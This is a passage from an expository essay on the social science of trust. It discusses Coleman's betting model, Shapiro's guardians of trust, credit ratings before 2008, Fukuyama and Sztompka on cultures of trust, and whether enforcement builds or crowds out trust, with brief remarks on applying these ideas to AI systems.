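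Zucker and Michael Darby later tested part of the theory on more recent collaborations in space science and geophysics, where researchers risk having partners take their ideas or data. Using interviews, *Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science and Geophysics* found that collaborations built more new structure when they needed trust more, and less when they already had trust to draw on. The history would lead one to expect this. However, scientists in a joint project can design their own rules, which few immigrants in 1890 could do.

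### When it pays to trust a stranger

Zucker did not ask how much protection a particular person needs before she should deal with a stranger. The American sociologist Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treats that decision as a bet. Let p be the chance that the trustee is honest, G what the truster gains if he is, and L what she loses if he isn't. On average, trusting him pays when

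p × G > (1 − p) × L

which is the same as saying that p must exceed L / (L + G).

Suppose the woman who bought the camera now wants a lens. A shop sells it for $120, and a stranger online asks $100. If he is honest she saves $20, and if he keeps the money and sends nothing she loses $100. Trusting him pays only if p exceeds 100/120, or about 0.83. If the marketplace refunds $80 to buyers who receive nothing, her possible loss falls to $20 and p need only exceed 0.5. With the refund, she should buy even from someone she thinks only 60 percent likely to send the lens, although it hasn't made the seller more honest.

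Guarantees are seldom free or perfectly reliable, and small defects matter more than one might expect. If the marketplace charges her $5 for the protection whatever happens, she gains $5 less when the deal goes well and loses $5 more when it goes badly. If it pays only three valid claims in four, an $80 refund is worth $60 to her on average.

| Arrangement | Gain if the seller is honest | Average loss if he is not | Trust pays if p exceeds |
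|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $20 | $100 | 0.83 |
| Refund of $80 | $20 | $20 | 0.50 |
| Refund of $80, for a $5 fee | $15 | $25 | 0.63 |
| Refund of $80, paid on three claims in four | $20 | $40 | 0.67 |

Refunds, warranties, collateral and deposit insurance mainly lower L. Licences, codes of conduct, inspections and the threat of losing a good rating mainly raise p, by keeping dishonest people out or making cheating less attractive. Some mechanisms do both, such as escrow services and courts that can award damages. An escrow service returns the buyer's money if the lens never comes, and a seller who knows this gains nothing by keeping the lens. Mark Granovetter objected that arrangements like these replace trust rather than produce it.

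Unlike either of these, information such as a credit report changes only the lender's estimate of p, not the borrower's honesty. Coleman thought p was often the hardest of the three quantities to know, which gives measures that lower L a practical advantage. If the buyer knows only that p is between 0.6 and 0.9, she cannot tell whether to buy the unprotected lens, but with a free and reliable refund of $80 she should buy it at any p in that range.

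Coleman's main example comes from a London merchant bank, Hambros. Late on a Friday, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the bank to say that a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. Waiting until Monday would cost him at least £20,000. The manager at Hambros asked an Amsterdam bank to pay, and within three minutes it confirmed that the yard had its money. Nobody signed anything. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which knew him and would have had to repay the £200,000 if he defaulted.

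Coleman called an intermediary like Hambros a *guarantor*. An *adviser* only recommends the trustee, and if the advice is bad, he loses credibility but no money. An *entrepreneur* gathers resources from many trusters and places them with others, as an investment bank does. In terms of the bet, an adviser changes the truster's estimate of p, while a guarantor reduces L. Anyone who wants to make a living as an intermediary needs to know a lot about possible trustees and appear highly trustworthy to possible trusters.

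In *On the Reliability of Trusting*, the economist Harvey James (2001) points out that Coleman's condition takes p as given without explaining what determines it. It also treats declining to trust as the only alternative to trusting, though people can insure themselves, monitor the trustee or sue him. These omissions matter because much of what institutions do is change p and supply such alternatives.

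### Shapiro's guardians

Shapiro began with the ways people can protect themselves. She uses the terms "principal" and "agent" from economics and law. A principal entrusts something to an agent, who acts on the principal's behalf, as a broker or a surgeon does. Principals can avoid trusting anyone, for example by keeping their savings in a mattress. They can also spread their risks, deal only with people they know, or write a contract that states what the agent must do.

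Each precaution has limits. People who avoid relying on others give up most of the benefits of living among specialists. In a single day a person relies on the water company, the cereal manufacturer and the television news, and cannot negotiate a contract with each. Many people hire a mechanic because they don't know which parts need replacing, so they couldn't specify the repairs in a contract. Someone who names an executor won't be alive to check whether the executor follows the will. Trust becomes *impersonal*, in Shapiro's sense, to the extent that the truster has no ties to the trustee and no way to instruct, observe or punish him.

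Here the people and organisations that Shapiro calls the guardians of trust step in. They include government agencies, professional bodies, private firms and the trustees themselves. She says they institutionalise distrust, an idea that Piotr Sztompka later made central to his account of democracy. They imitate the private precautions on behalf of people they will never meet.

*Procedural norms* imitate the contract. Since nobody can specify the right outcome of every operation or investment, they specify how the trustee must proceed. Company directors, for example, have to find out what the company is worth before they agree to sell it. Shapiro cites a case in which the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for accepting a $688 million takeover offer after a hasty two-hour meeting. Such norms raise p if carelessness is the main danger. But a trustee who follows every step may still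 make a bad decision, and the norms still allow many botched repairs and unnecessary surgeries.

*Limits on conflicts of interest* also imitate the contract. A cautious client might forbid her financial adviser to take commission from the funds he recommends, and a general rule gives the same protection to clients who would never have thought to ask for it. Guardians make officials put their shares in blind trusts, require outsiders on company boards and restrict moves between government and the industries it regulates. These measures target temptation rather than the trustee's character. Their drawback is that a person with no connection to an industry often knows less about it.

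*Entry restrictions* imitate choosing someone familiar. A patient cannot ask her family about every surgeon, so a licensing board checks surgeons' training and examines them before they may operate. Apprenticeships, references and background checks serve the same purpose. They raise p by changing who gets the chance to be trusted. Shapiro doubts whether anyone can predict misconduct well enough to justify some of these barriers. She also points out that societies apply them unevenly, with many for doctors and lawyers but few for child-care workers or prospective bank owners.

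*Policing* imitates the way people watch and punish those they know. A shopkeeper notices when her assistant's till is short, and an auditor checks a company's accounts for thousands of shareholders. Shapiro's examples include surprise inspections, undercover work, magazine fact checkers and inspectors who certify kosher meat. Offenders may lose a licence, pay a fine or go to prison.

James models how this raises p. In his model, an employee gains by shirking but dislikes breaking his promise, and people differ in how much they dislike it. Suppose shirking is worth $30 to him. If nobody checks, he works honestly only if he dislikes breaking his word at least as much as losing $30. Now add an inspection that catches one shirker in five, who then forfeits a wage of $100. The expected penalty is $20, so a dislike equivalent to losing $10 is enough. Policing makes some less scrupulous people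 act honestly, but it costs money and doesn't deter those who expect never to be caught. Sanctions can work without being used. Bachmann and Inkpen argue that the law works best when both sides know only vaguely that penalties exist, since going to court is expensive and often ends the relationship.

*Insurance-like arrangements*, which imitate the spreading of risk, include malpractice insurance, collateral, warranties and the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. They lower L, but they can also change p. A trustee whose insurer will pay for his mistakes may become careless. If the guarantee on the lens made sellers so careless that p fell from 0.6 to 0.45, the buyer should refuse the deal even though her threshold had dropped to 0.5. Other scholars Shapiro cites think insurance improves conduct, because insurers inspect their customers, demand records and charge less to those with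 few claims. Which effect is larger probably depends on how closely the insurer can watch its customers.

### Who guards the guardians

Shapiro's paradox arises because guardians are themselves trustees. People rely on a licensing board or an auditor because they cannot judge a surgeon's work or see inside a company, and the same ignorance prevents them from judging the board or the auditor. Guardians usually know more than the public, work out of its sight and need discretion to do their job. Insurers also make promises that may fall due years later.

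If guardians are trustees, they can betray trust as other trustees do. An inspector with the power to stop a profitable fraud can also take money to let it continue. Even without a bribe, a guardian can have a financial reason to overlook problems. An accounting firm may earn half its revenue or more from a single client, and an honest but damning report could end that relationship. Auditors of AI systems face the same difficulty if the developers pay them. Some swindlers seek out inspection, hoping that a lax inspector will pass them and the certificate will attract customers. Others invent a guardian. Shapiro describes promoters who assured investors that their money was insured by a company with an impressive name and a logo much like the federal deposit insurer's. The company had no assets, and the promoters or their associates often ran it.

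Shapiro adds that when guardians fail, societies respond with more guardians. A regulator supervises the auditors who check the managers, and someone then has to supervise the regulator. She concludes that trust "guards the guardians," since each new guardian is also a trustee who needs guarding.

Finally, every layer makes some things worse. It adds an official who could be corrupted and a certificate that could be forged, and people who rely on the certificate stop checking for themselves. Tighter rules also make honest trustees less useful. Shapiro quotes a discussion in which journalists complained that their conventions sometimes forced them to print a statement they knew was a lie, because a reporter could not refute it in his own voice. She concludes that the more people control trust, the less satisfied they will be with what trustees do for them.

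It is hard to dispute that guardians are trustees and that some will misbehave. The claim that failure leads to more guardians is a generalisation about how societies behave, not a logical necessity. The argument about layers shows that new opportunities for abuse appear, but not that total abuse increases. A second auditor can take a bribe, but if he works independently, the fraud now needs two bribes. Shapiro was aware of the difficulty. She ended by asking why people so rarely seize all these opportunities, and she conceded that strangers still trust one another despite everything she had described.

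### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit ratings are a good test because Shapiro described their weak point two decades before they failed. A rating agency grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors use the grades, but the borrowers usually pay for them. In the 1980s, the president of a small firm that charged investors told a reporter that "sometimes you've got to wonder" about competitors paid by the borrowers they graded. Shapiro also noted that companies were adjusting their deals to get the ratings they needed.

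In the 2000s banks bundled thousands of home loans together and sold bonds that paid out as the homeowners repaid. Holders of the junior bonds took the first losses, which was supposed to make the senior bonds very safe. The agencies gave many of these bonds their highest grade, triple-A. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. In 2006 Moody's gave the grade to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83 percent of those it had rated triple-A that year.

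The case closely fits the first half of the paradox. Investors relied on the agencies because they couldn't examine thousands of mortgages themselves, and for the same reason they couldn't easily tell whether the agencies had examined them properly. The banks that paid for the ratings could take their business to a competing agency. But the commission also blamed bad computer models and a lack of resources, so much of the failure may have been error rather than betrayal. An agency paid by investors could have made the same mistakes about house prices. Shapiro's theory covers incompetent guardians as well as corrupt ones, though the remedies differ.

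The ratings also made the damage worse. Many pension funds and other investors could buy only highly rated bonds, so triple-A ratings let cautious investors put money into bonds they would otherwise have avoided. Insurers then sold guarantees on the bonds, and buyers valued those guarantees partly because the same agencies had given the insurers excellent ratings. The rating seemed to raise p and the guarantee seemed to lower L, but both depended on the same judgments about the housing market. When house prices fell, the bonds and several of the insurers got into trouble together.

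Later events only partly support the idea of an endless spiral. In 2010 Congress added a guardian by creating an office within the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, to oversee the rating agencies. But the same law required federal agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, so that banks and funds would depend on ratings less. Shapiro's argument leaves out that societies sometimes respond to a failed guardian by relying on it less.

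### Why overlapping checks need not form an endless chain

The regress is endless only if every guardian needs another one above it, but guardians can also work side by side and catch one another's mistakes. Shapiro describes such a system in the American stock market of the 1980s, with company boards, stock exchanges, auditors, state and federal regulators, lawyers eager to sue and an insurance fund for customers of failed brokers. Lawyers who sue over false accounts give auditors a reason to be careful, even though they don't supervise them. Shapiro accepts that overlapping controls can provide protection when one of them fails, but adds that a single failure can also cause a series of others among institutions that depend on one another.

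How much protection a second guardian adds depends on whether it judges independently of the first. If two inspectors each miss one bad bond in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. If one copies the other, both will miss one in ten, and investors will feel safer for no good reason. The more the bond insurers relied on the agencies' ratings, the more they resembled the inspector who copies.

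Coleman saw the same thing happen on a small scale among sociologists at Columbia University in the early 1950s. Professors had little contact with graduate students but talked to one another about them constantly. One would praise a student because a colleague had, and the colleague would take the praise as confirmation of his own opinion. A student's reputation could rise quickly in this way on very little evidence, then collapse when one professor saw some disappointing work.

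A guardian must be independent, and someone must also act on what it finds. The banks that bundled mortgages hired Clayton Holdings to check samples of the loans. According to the inquiry commission, Clayton found that 28 percent of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007 failed to meet the required standards, and the banks accepted 39 percent of the failing loans anyway. The banks did not tell investors, who had the most reason to care. Clayton worked for the banks and had no duty to warn anyone else.

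Checking can also end with people seeing the result for themselves. Coleman thought that people judge a trustee most accurately from his performance, without an intermediary. The buyer who opens her parcel can see whether it contains a working lens, and if enough buyers find broken ones, a certificate won't protect the seller for long. This works well for lenses because the result comes within days and is easy to recognise. A bond backed by thirty-year mortgages can look sound for years while house prices rise, and during that time investors have to rely almost entirely on the guardians.

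## Shared norms and cultures of trust: Fukuyama and Sztompka

Shapiro ended by asking why people who could abuse trust so rarely do. The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama's answer was that most of them grew up with norms that forbid it. In *Trust: The Social Virtues and the Creation of Prosperity* (1995), he argued that licences, audits and contracts are a poor substitute for such norms. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka was writing in the same years about a country where few people seemed to trust anything public. He agreed that culture matters but thought governments could change it by designing better institutions.

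### Norms that a community already shares

Suppose a furniture maker with fifteen employees wants to have fifteen hundred. At that size, he couldn't buy all the timber, hire everybody and manage the cash himself, so he would have to give these jobs to strangers. If he and the people he hires all think it shameful to take a bribe from a supplier, he can give a new purchasing manager a budget and let her spend it without close supervision. Otherwise he needs a longer contract, a second signature on every order and an auditor. The firm may still grow, but these safeguards cost money and slow it down.

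Fukuyama compared the extra cost to a tax that distrustful societies pay on everything they do. *The Limits of Trust*, a review of the book in The National Interest, explains the point using transaction costs, the costs of reaching and enforcing agreements. These are lower in high-trust societies, which therefore find it easier to form large private companies.

The definition of trust behind this argument is narrower than most. The Acton Institute's review quotes it as the expectation of "regular, honest, and cooperative behavior" from other members of one's community, based on norms they all share. This is close to generalised trust, but it may not extend to people outside the community.

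Fukuyama considered law, contract and economic rationality necessary but insufficient. He wrote that they must be "leavened with reciprocity, moral obligation, duty toward community, and trust", which he said come from habit rather than calculation.

His case is strongest in situations the rules don't cover. A contract can specify which suppliers the purchasing manager must use, but if a flood closes the sawmill, she has to decide for herself, guided by her idea of what a decent employee does. Enforcement also depends on norms. If most judges and auditors would refuse a bribe out of habit, even when nobody is watching, Shapiro's chain of guardians can end with them.

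### Families and strangers

Fukuyama supported the argument by comparing countries. According to The National Interest, he classed China, Italy, France and Korea as low-trust societies and ranked Japan and Germany highest for trust. Another Acton Institute article adds the United States to the high-trust group and Latin America to the societies centred on the family.

"Low-trust" is a slightly misleading label, because people in these societies may trust their relatives completely. Fukuyama argued that strong families can keep companies small. An owner who trusts only his family can appoint only as many managers as he has capable relatives, and the company may break up when his children inherit it. One of Fukuyama's examples is Wang Laboratories, an American computer maker whose Chinese-born founder made his son president in 1986, ahead of more experienced managers. The company filed for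 bankruptcy in 1992. The example is weaker than it looks, because Wang sold word processors and minicomputers, and cheap personal computers were destroying that market for every manufacturer. In Japan, by contrast, merchant families often adopted a capable outsider as heir.

The classification of countries has drawn several objections. Korea has some of the world's largest companies, the family-controlled conglomerates known as chaebol. Fukuyama raised this problem himself and asked whether a state can "fill the gap left by culture". He said no, partly because few states could do it as competently as Korea's. He may be right, but he concedes that the Korean government achieved something that was supposed to require shared norms. Germany poses the opposite problem, since much of its industrial strength lies in medium-sized family firms.

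Surveys don't fit the classification well either. Around 1990, about six in ten Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey said that most people can be trusted, a higher share than in Japan or West Germany. The findings behind Macy and Sato's simulations also show less trust in Japan than in the United States. Fukuyama could reply that the question is vague, and that Chinese respondents took "most people" to mean neighbours and colleagues. That is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test with surveys.

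A more basic problem is that the ranking rests on Fukuyama's own judgment, as The National Interest points out. If he judged a society's trust partly by the kind of companies it had, he could not also use trust to explain those companies. Testing his explanation properly requires a separate measure of trust.

### A test across countries

In *Trust in Large Organizations* (1997), the economists La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes, Shleifer and Vishny used answers to the World Values Survey as that measure. The survey had asked roughly 1,000 people in each of 40 countries whether most people can be trusted. They reasoned that trust should matter most in large organisations. Repeated dealings keep relatives and business partners honest, but an official who needs help from a colleague in another department may never meet that person again, so both have to rely on general goodwill.

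They compared countries statistically, holding average income constant because richer countries also have more trust. The table shows the differences they found when a country had one standard deviation more trust, or about 15 percentage points. These differences are also given in standard deviations, a common measure of how widely countries vary.

| Measure | Countries | Difference with 15 points more trust |
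|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of the courts | 27 | +0.7 |
| Freedom from corruption | 33 | +0.3 |
| Quality of the bureaucracy | 33 | +0.3 |
| Tax compliance | 32 | +0.3 |
| Participation in civic activities | 33 | +0.7 |
| Membership of professional associations | 33 | +1.0 |
| Size of the largest companies | 26 | +0.5 |

The last row bears most directly on Fukuyama's argument. The economists divided the sales of a country's 20 largest listed companies by its national product. The coefficient on trust was 0.4927, with a standard error of 0.1657, so a country with 15 percentage points more trust had a ratio about 7 percentage points higher on average. The estimate is imprecise because it covers only 26 countries, and the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points.

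They also tested the claim about families, using survey answers on how much people trusted their own. When the calculation included both kinds of trust, the coefficient was 0.654 for trust in people and −0.563 for trust in family. Large companies were smaller in countries where people trusted their families more, as Fukuyama had predicted. The two coefficients don't show which kind of trust matters more, because one variable is a share of respondents and the other is a score from 0 to 4.

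The measure of company size is rough. It counts a listed chaebol as a success for trust, although Fukuyama considered Korea a low-trust society, and it leaves out large companies that are not listed. It also favours small countries with a few multinationals that sell mostly abroad. Most socialist countries dropped out for lack of data, which removes some of the most interesting societies for testing the theory. The scores for courts, corruption and bureaucracy come from the opinions of investors and business analysts, who may rate a prosperous, orderly country well on everything.

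The bigger problem is that people may trust one another because their courts and companies work well, rather than the reverse. La Porta and colleagues tried to deal with this by using religion. Robert Putnam had argued that the Catholic Church discouraged trust between equals in Italy by placing people under a hierarchy. Across countries, the share of people who were Catholic, Eastern Orthodox or Muslim had a correlation of −0.61 with trust. The economists used this share to predict each country's trust, then related the predicted trust to the performance of its organisations, and got similar results.

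The method assumes that religion affects courts and companies only through trust. La Porta and colleagues themselves thought that hierarchical religion and distrust might both reflect something deeper, perhaps institutions that had long worked badly. The study is good evidence that large organisations and trust in strangers go together, but it can't establish whether shared norms produced the good institutions or the institutions produced the trust. Fukuyama and Sztompka disagree on this question.

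### How Sztompka's truster decides

In *Mistrusting Civility*, Sztompka defined trust as a bet on what other people will do when they could do otherwise. Nobody trusts a convict to stay in prison, because the convict has no choice. A bet also requires action. A woman who thinks a new bank is probably sound has only what Sztompka calls confidence, and she trusts the bank when she deposits her savings. (Luhmann used "confidence" differently, for people who have not considered an alternative.)

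Suppose a woman in Kraków in 1994 is considering depositing money in a bank she has never dealt with. In a chapter of *Trust in Contemporary Society*, edited by Sasaki (2019), Sztompka lists reputation, credentials, performance and appearance as the evidence people look for in such a case. She can ask other depositors about the bank, check its licence, find out whether it has paid interest on time, and look at its lobby, which is the least informative evidence and the easiest to fake.

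The more she expects of the bank, the more evidence she needs, because the bank is more likely to disappoint her. Sztompka ranked expectations from modest to demanding. The most modest is that the bank will open on time and add up her balance correctly. A more demanding one is that it will treat her as fairly as a customer with political connections, and the most demanding is that it would help her at its own expense.

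Two people with the same evidence may still decide differently whether to trust. In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, Sztompka (1997) added two influences on this decision besides the truster's estimate of the trustee. These are the basic trustfulness she acquires in her upbringing and the pressure that her society's culture puts on everyone in it. In a *culture of trust*, people may think her rude if she demands proof from everyone, while in a *culture of distrust*, they will call her a fool for depositing her money.

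### How a culture of trust grows and decays

In *Trust: A Sociological Theory* (1999), Sztompka named five conditions that favour a culture of trust: coherent norms, stability, transparency, familiarity and accountability. For the woman in Kraków, norms are coherent if law, morality and custom agree on what a bank owes her. Stability means the banking rules will be the same next year, and transparency means she can find out how the bank is doing. Banking is familiar to her if she has used banks like this one before. Accountability means she can turn to a court or regulator if the bank cheats her.

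Sztompka's five conditions affect trust in different ways. Accountability gives a bank a reason to behave, and transparency helps customers notice if it doesn't. Familiarity and stability may only make them comfortable. A villager can be familiar with a policeman who has taken bribes for thirty years, but she would be wrong to trust him. A country could therefore meet some of these conditions and have more trust without having more trustworthy people.

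Trust grows when people take the risk of trusting others and mostly turn out to be right. In Sztompka's account, conduct that just happens at first becomes what people usually do, and eventually what they think everyone should do. By then the norm covers strangers as well as acquaintances, and people disapprove of those who break it. Such a culture tends to persist, so parents can pass it on to their children.

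A loss of trust can also reinforce itself. If enough bets on other people fail, it becomes reasonable to distrust everyone, and people start to admire those who outwit the system. People then gain less by being honest. Sztompka thought this was happening in Poland in the early 1990s. In polls he collected, 87 percent said that politicians cared only about their own interests and careers, and 60 percent thought the official figures for inflation or economic growth were false. About 36 percent of savings were in foreign currency, and 29 percent of people were seriously considering emigration.

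Some of these figures are weak evidence of distrust. Saving in dollars was prudent because Poland had just been through hyperinflation, and people emigrate for higher wages as well as out of lost trust in their country. Sztompka also noticed that Poles who tried hard to evade taxes gave large sums to a telethon for sick children, so evidently they could still trust strangers when the state was not involved.

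People who can't trust find substitutes. Sztompka's examples include bribery, private guards, faith in a strong leader, a preference for foreign goods, and retreat into a closed group of relatives or people of the same origin. The closed group looks much like Fukuyama's family-centred society. Fukuyama argues that people don't trust strangers because their culture centres on the family, but in Sztompka's account they may turn to the family because they have been let down in public life. Both could be right about different countries, and researchers could not tell which explanation applied to a given country from a survey taken at a single moment.

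### Distrust as a principle of democracy

Sztompka claimed that democracies produce trust by institutionalising distrust. Their constitutions are designed for the possibility that people in power will abuse it. Officials therefore have to face elections, leave office when their terms end and obey courts they don't control, and journalists are free to investigate them. Mark Warren explains in his introduction to a volume on democracy and trust that liberal democracy arose from distrust of traditional political and religious authorities.

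Sztompka called the connection between checks and trust doubly paradoxical, because trust grows out of distrust and checks build the most trust when people seldom use them, keeping them in reserve for serious breaches. Suppose a mayor could pocket $50,000 from a building contract. Auditors examine one contract in four, and if they catch him he loses a job and pension worth $300,000 to him. His expected loss is $75,000, more than he would gain, so he leaves the money alone. The auditors find nothing, no case comes to court, and the residents are right to trust him with the contract.

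This is the same deterrence as in James's model of policing. The people who wrote the rules assumed that any mayor might steal, and the residents expect that this one won't, partly because of those rules. These attitudes don't conflict, because different people hold them about different things. It also isn't surprising that the punishment goes unused.

The condition that checks should be used sparingly makes sense for prosecutions, impeachments and other sanctions, but not for inspections or elections. The mayor behaves only if the auditors examine one contract in four, and elections take place on schedule whether or not anyone has misbehaved. Even for sanctions, rare use is more plausibly a result of good conduct than a cause of trust. If a prosecutor dropped half the cases to protect public confidence, the mayor's expected loss would fall to $37,500 and he would be better off stealing.

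Rare use of checks is also hard for the public to interpret. Two cities might each catch and try eight officials for theft in a year, when ten officials stole in one city and a hundred in the other. Unless residents have other evidence that the checks work, they can't tell whether trials are rare because few officials steal or because few thieves are caught.

Sztompka's claim goes beyond deterrence theory in holding that checks eventually change the culture, so that people come to expect decent behaviour without thinking about the penalty. But his own definition of trust creates a difficulty for this claim. A mayor who was certain to be caught would be in much the same position as the convict, and nobody would need to trust him. The checks must therefore be strong enough to reassure people but still leave the mayor a choice. Experimenters have since tested whether sanctions encourage trust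 or replace it.

The record of democracies only partly supports Sztompka. Warren observes that as countries became more democratic, citizens subjected authorities to more oversight and trusted them less. In *Trust-mistrust in European Democracies* (2001), the political scientist Mattei Dogan found that many citizens lacked confidence in parliaments, parties, courts and the police. Sztompka accepted much of this in *Worrying about trust*, his review of Dogan's later edited collection on distrust in 30 European democracies.

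But Dogan also found that Europeans did not challenge the legitimacy of democracy itself and could imagine no realistic alternative. They may just be resigned, or they may trust the system while distrusting the politicians in it, which is roughly what institutionalised distrust is meant to allow. *Rethinking political distrust* distinguishes "liberal distrust", which scholars consider good for democracy, from citizens' distrust of government and political institutions, which threatens it. Sztompka's argument is about liberal distrust, so a poll that finds little confidence in politicians doesn't refute it.

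Poland later provided something closer to a test. In *Mind the Gap*, Jonski used surveys from 2002 to 2021 to track public opinion of the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down laws. At first many Poles knew little about it, and those with an opinion tended to think well of it, which fits the idea of a check that works in the background. In 2015 rival parliamentary majorities fought over the appointment of its judges. More people then had an opinion, and negative views came to outnumber positive ones, as they did for the chambers of parliament. The Tribunal lost its goodwill after parties fought for control of it, not by striking down too many laws, so the case mainly suggests that a check reassures people only while they believe it is independent.

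### Whether institutions can create trust

Fukuyama and Sztompka agree more than their reputations suggest. In *Trust and Emerging Democracy* (1996), Sztompka blamed most of the post-communist countries' difficulties on missing cultural resources, above all trust, an argument Fukuyama could also have made. Both also thought habits change slowly. Sztompka cited the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, who estimated that a country could change its laws in months and its economy in years, but that its citizens' habits might take decades to change.

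Fukuyama and Sztompka disagree about how much a government can do to build trust. Fukuyama called the habits that support capitalism and democracy premodern. They come from families, religion and old customs, and laws can't create them. Sztompka thought culture was the easiest of the three influences on trust to change through political measures. He advised governments to stick to their reforms, apply the law equally and protect personal and property rights. He warned against presenting reforms as experiments, since people who expect a reversal won't plan far ahead. He expected appeals to the benefits of trust to achieve little because nobody trusted the people making them.

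That last remark creates a difficulty for his programme. New courts and regulators need honest judges and inspectors, and a distrustful country has to recruit them from its own population. If people there admire those who cheat the state, some of the recruits will cheat too. Fukuyama's view explains why copying another country's constitution often disappoints.

Sztompka could cite Poland as evidence, since he added a note when his chapter went to press that trust there was already recovering in every respect he had described. The note gave no figures, and economic growth may have contributed as much to the recovery as democratic institutions. Poland also started with shared norms from the Catholic Church, strong families and the memory of Solidarity, the mass movement that had opposed communist rule. The case suggests that institutions can extend existing norms to public life, but it doesn't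 show that they can create trust where no norms exist.

The survey data don't settle the matter either. La Porta and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between countries' levels of trust in the early 1980s and the early 1990s. This could reflect old habits or stable institutions, since most countries kept much the same institutions over those ten years. Sztompka himself moved closer to Fukuyama in a later article on the "moral turn" in sociology, where he argued that democracy depends on a moral fabric of trust, reciprocity and solidarity as well as on institutions. The evidence most plausibly suggests that institutions can make it safer to trust strangers, and that they do so much better where enough people already think cheating is wrong.

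Neither theory was meant for a trustee without an upbringing, so applying them to an AI system requires inference. Fukuyama described the family as the main way people learn their culture and pass on its values. An AI system has no family and doesn't have to live with its neighbours' disapproval. A model trained on human writing might still follow a community's norms, but people would need to know whether it kept to them in situations the rules didn't cover, as the purchasing manager did after the flood. If it didn't, they would have to rely on law and contract alone, which Fukuyama thought insufficient even for people. Sztompka's approach is more promising, because a truster can examine reputation, credentials and performance without knowing how the trustee was raised. But he treats trust as a bet on human actions, so accountability would have to extend to the developer and the operator.

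## Whether enforcement builds trust or replaces it

Sztompka expected people who live under reliable checks to come to trust one another without thinking about the checks. Many social scientists have argued the opposite, that people who can rely on a court or a contract need trust less and may lose the habit of it. The two sides disagree partly about what "trust" means and partly about facts that experiments can test.

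### Substitutes for trust

Suppose a homeowner pays a roofer she doesn't know $20,000 for a new roof. Their contract, which a court would enforce, requires him to repair any leak in the first two years at his own expense. The sociologist Mark Granovetter held that institutional safeguards are a functional substitute for trust, meaning they do the same job in a different way. On his view, the homeowner needs the contract because she doesn't trust the roofer, and it lets her manage without trusting him.

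Shapiro replied that a safeguard replaces trust only if it removes nearly all uncertainty. The roofer's contract leaves much of it, since he could use cheap nails that fail in the third year or go out of business in the first. If trust means accepting vulnerability, Shapiro has the better argument, because the homeowner is still vulnerable, though with less at stake.

Other writers define trust by the reason for the expectation. *Enhancing feelings of security* (Spadaro, Gangl and colleagues, 2020) describes the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi's distinction between trust and *assurance*. The homeowner trusts the roofer if she expects good work because she thinks he means well, but she has only assurance if she expects it because bad work would cost him money. By this definition, a sanction that works replaces trust almost automatically.

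The political theorist Russell Hardin distinguished trust from enforcement differently. As Cook explains in *Trust in Society*, Hardin thought that one person trusts another when she believes he has some reason to take her interests into account. The roofer's wish to keep her as a customer would count as such a reason, but Hardin treated legal control as separate from trust.

Hardin, Karen Cook and Margaret Levi also argued in a 2005 book that much cooperation needs no trust. *Whom Can We Trust?*, a later volume from the same research programme, repeats that trust is only one source of cooperation, and not always the best one. Immigrants, for example, often fall victim to people from their own country whom they had thought trustworthy. They might do better if they trusted less and had labour inspectors to protect them. On this view, people mainly want the result, such as a dry house for the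 homeowner, so little would be lost if a safeguard replaced trust entirely, as long as it kept working.

But *Whom Can We Trust?* also credits state institutions with helping trust to begin, because they let people start with small risks and insure them if their trust fails. According to Cook, the sociologist Carol Heimer similarly argued that safeguards people adopt out of distrust can help trust develop, since they limit losses while people learn about each other. How well this works depends on what people can learn while the safeguard is in force.

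### What a sanction hides

Social scientists say that enforcement *crowds out* trust when it displaces the motives and beliefs that trust would otherwise rest on. The simplest explanation is that if a sanction explains why someone behaves well, others can't learn much about that person's character from the behaviour.

In the earlier camera lens example, a buyer without protection should order from the stranger only if the chance that he sends the lens is above 83 percent. Suppose that 60 of every 100 sellers always send the lens, and the other 40 send it only one time in four unless something makes them. The chance that a first lens arrives is then 70 percent, so she doesn't buy.

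Now suppose the marketplace refunds $80 from its own funds to buyers who receive nothing. The sellers behave as before, but she now needs only a 50 percent chance that the lens will arrive, so she buys. If it arrives, the chance that her seller is reliable rises from 60 to 86 percent, because 60 of the 70 sellers in 100 who would have sent it are reliable. The chance that he sends the next one is about 89 percent, and she would now buy from him without the offer of a refund.

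Suppose instead that the marketplace fines cheats so heavily that all 100 sellers send the lens. She can buy safely, but she learns nothing about the seller when the lens arrives. The chance that he is reliable is still 60 percent, and she would be right to refuse to deal with him on a site without fines. This suggests that covering the truster's loss leaves more room for trust to grow than controlling the trustee's conduct.

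She does learn from buying under the fines that they work. After fifty purchases she may rely on the marketplace completely and still think no better of its sellers than she did at the start. Enforcement can therefore build system trust without building trust in strangers.

A buyer's ignorance about the sellers matters only if the sanction may be absent next time. A depositor with a permanent state guarantee doesn't need to judge her banker's character. But a roofer may find a rotten beam that the contract doesn't mention, and the homeowner doesn't know whether he would tell her. Someone who had watched an AI agent only under close supervision would have the same difficulty predicting what it would do unsupervised.

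Sanctions may undermine trust as well as hide people's motives. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara, 2015) describes several ways this could happen. People may attribute their own honesty to the penalty and come to see themselves as less honest than they are. They may take the offer of a contract as a sign of distrust and feel less obliged to behave well. Enforcement can also keep dishonest sellers in a market that wary buyers would otherwise have driven them out of, so buyers who later deal with them without protection face more risk.

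### Experiments on contracts and ratings

In 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan ran the best-known experiments on contracts. Participants played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with one anonymous partner, under either a binding or a non-binding contract. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. According to Kuwabara, binding contracts secured cooperation but undermined trust, and people cooperated less once the contracts ended. Non-binding contracts kept cooperation fairly high without the later drop.

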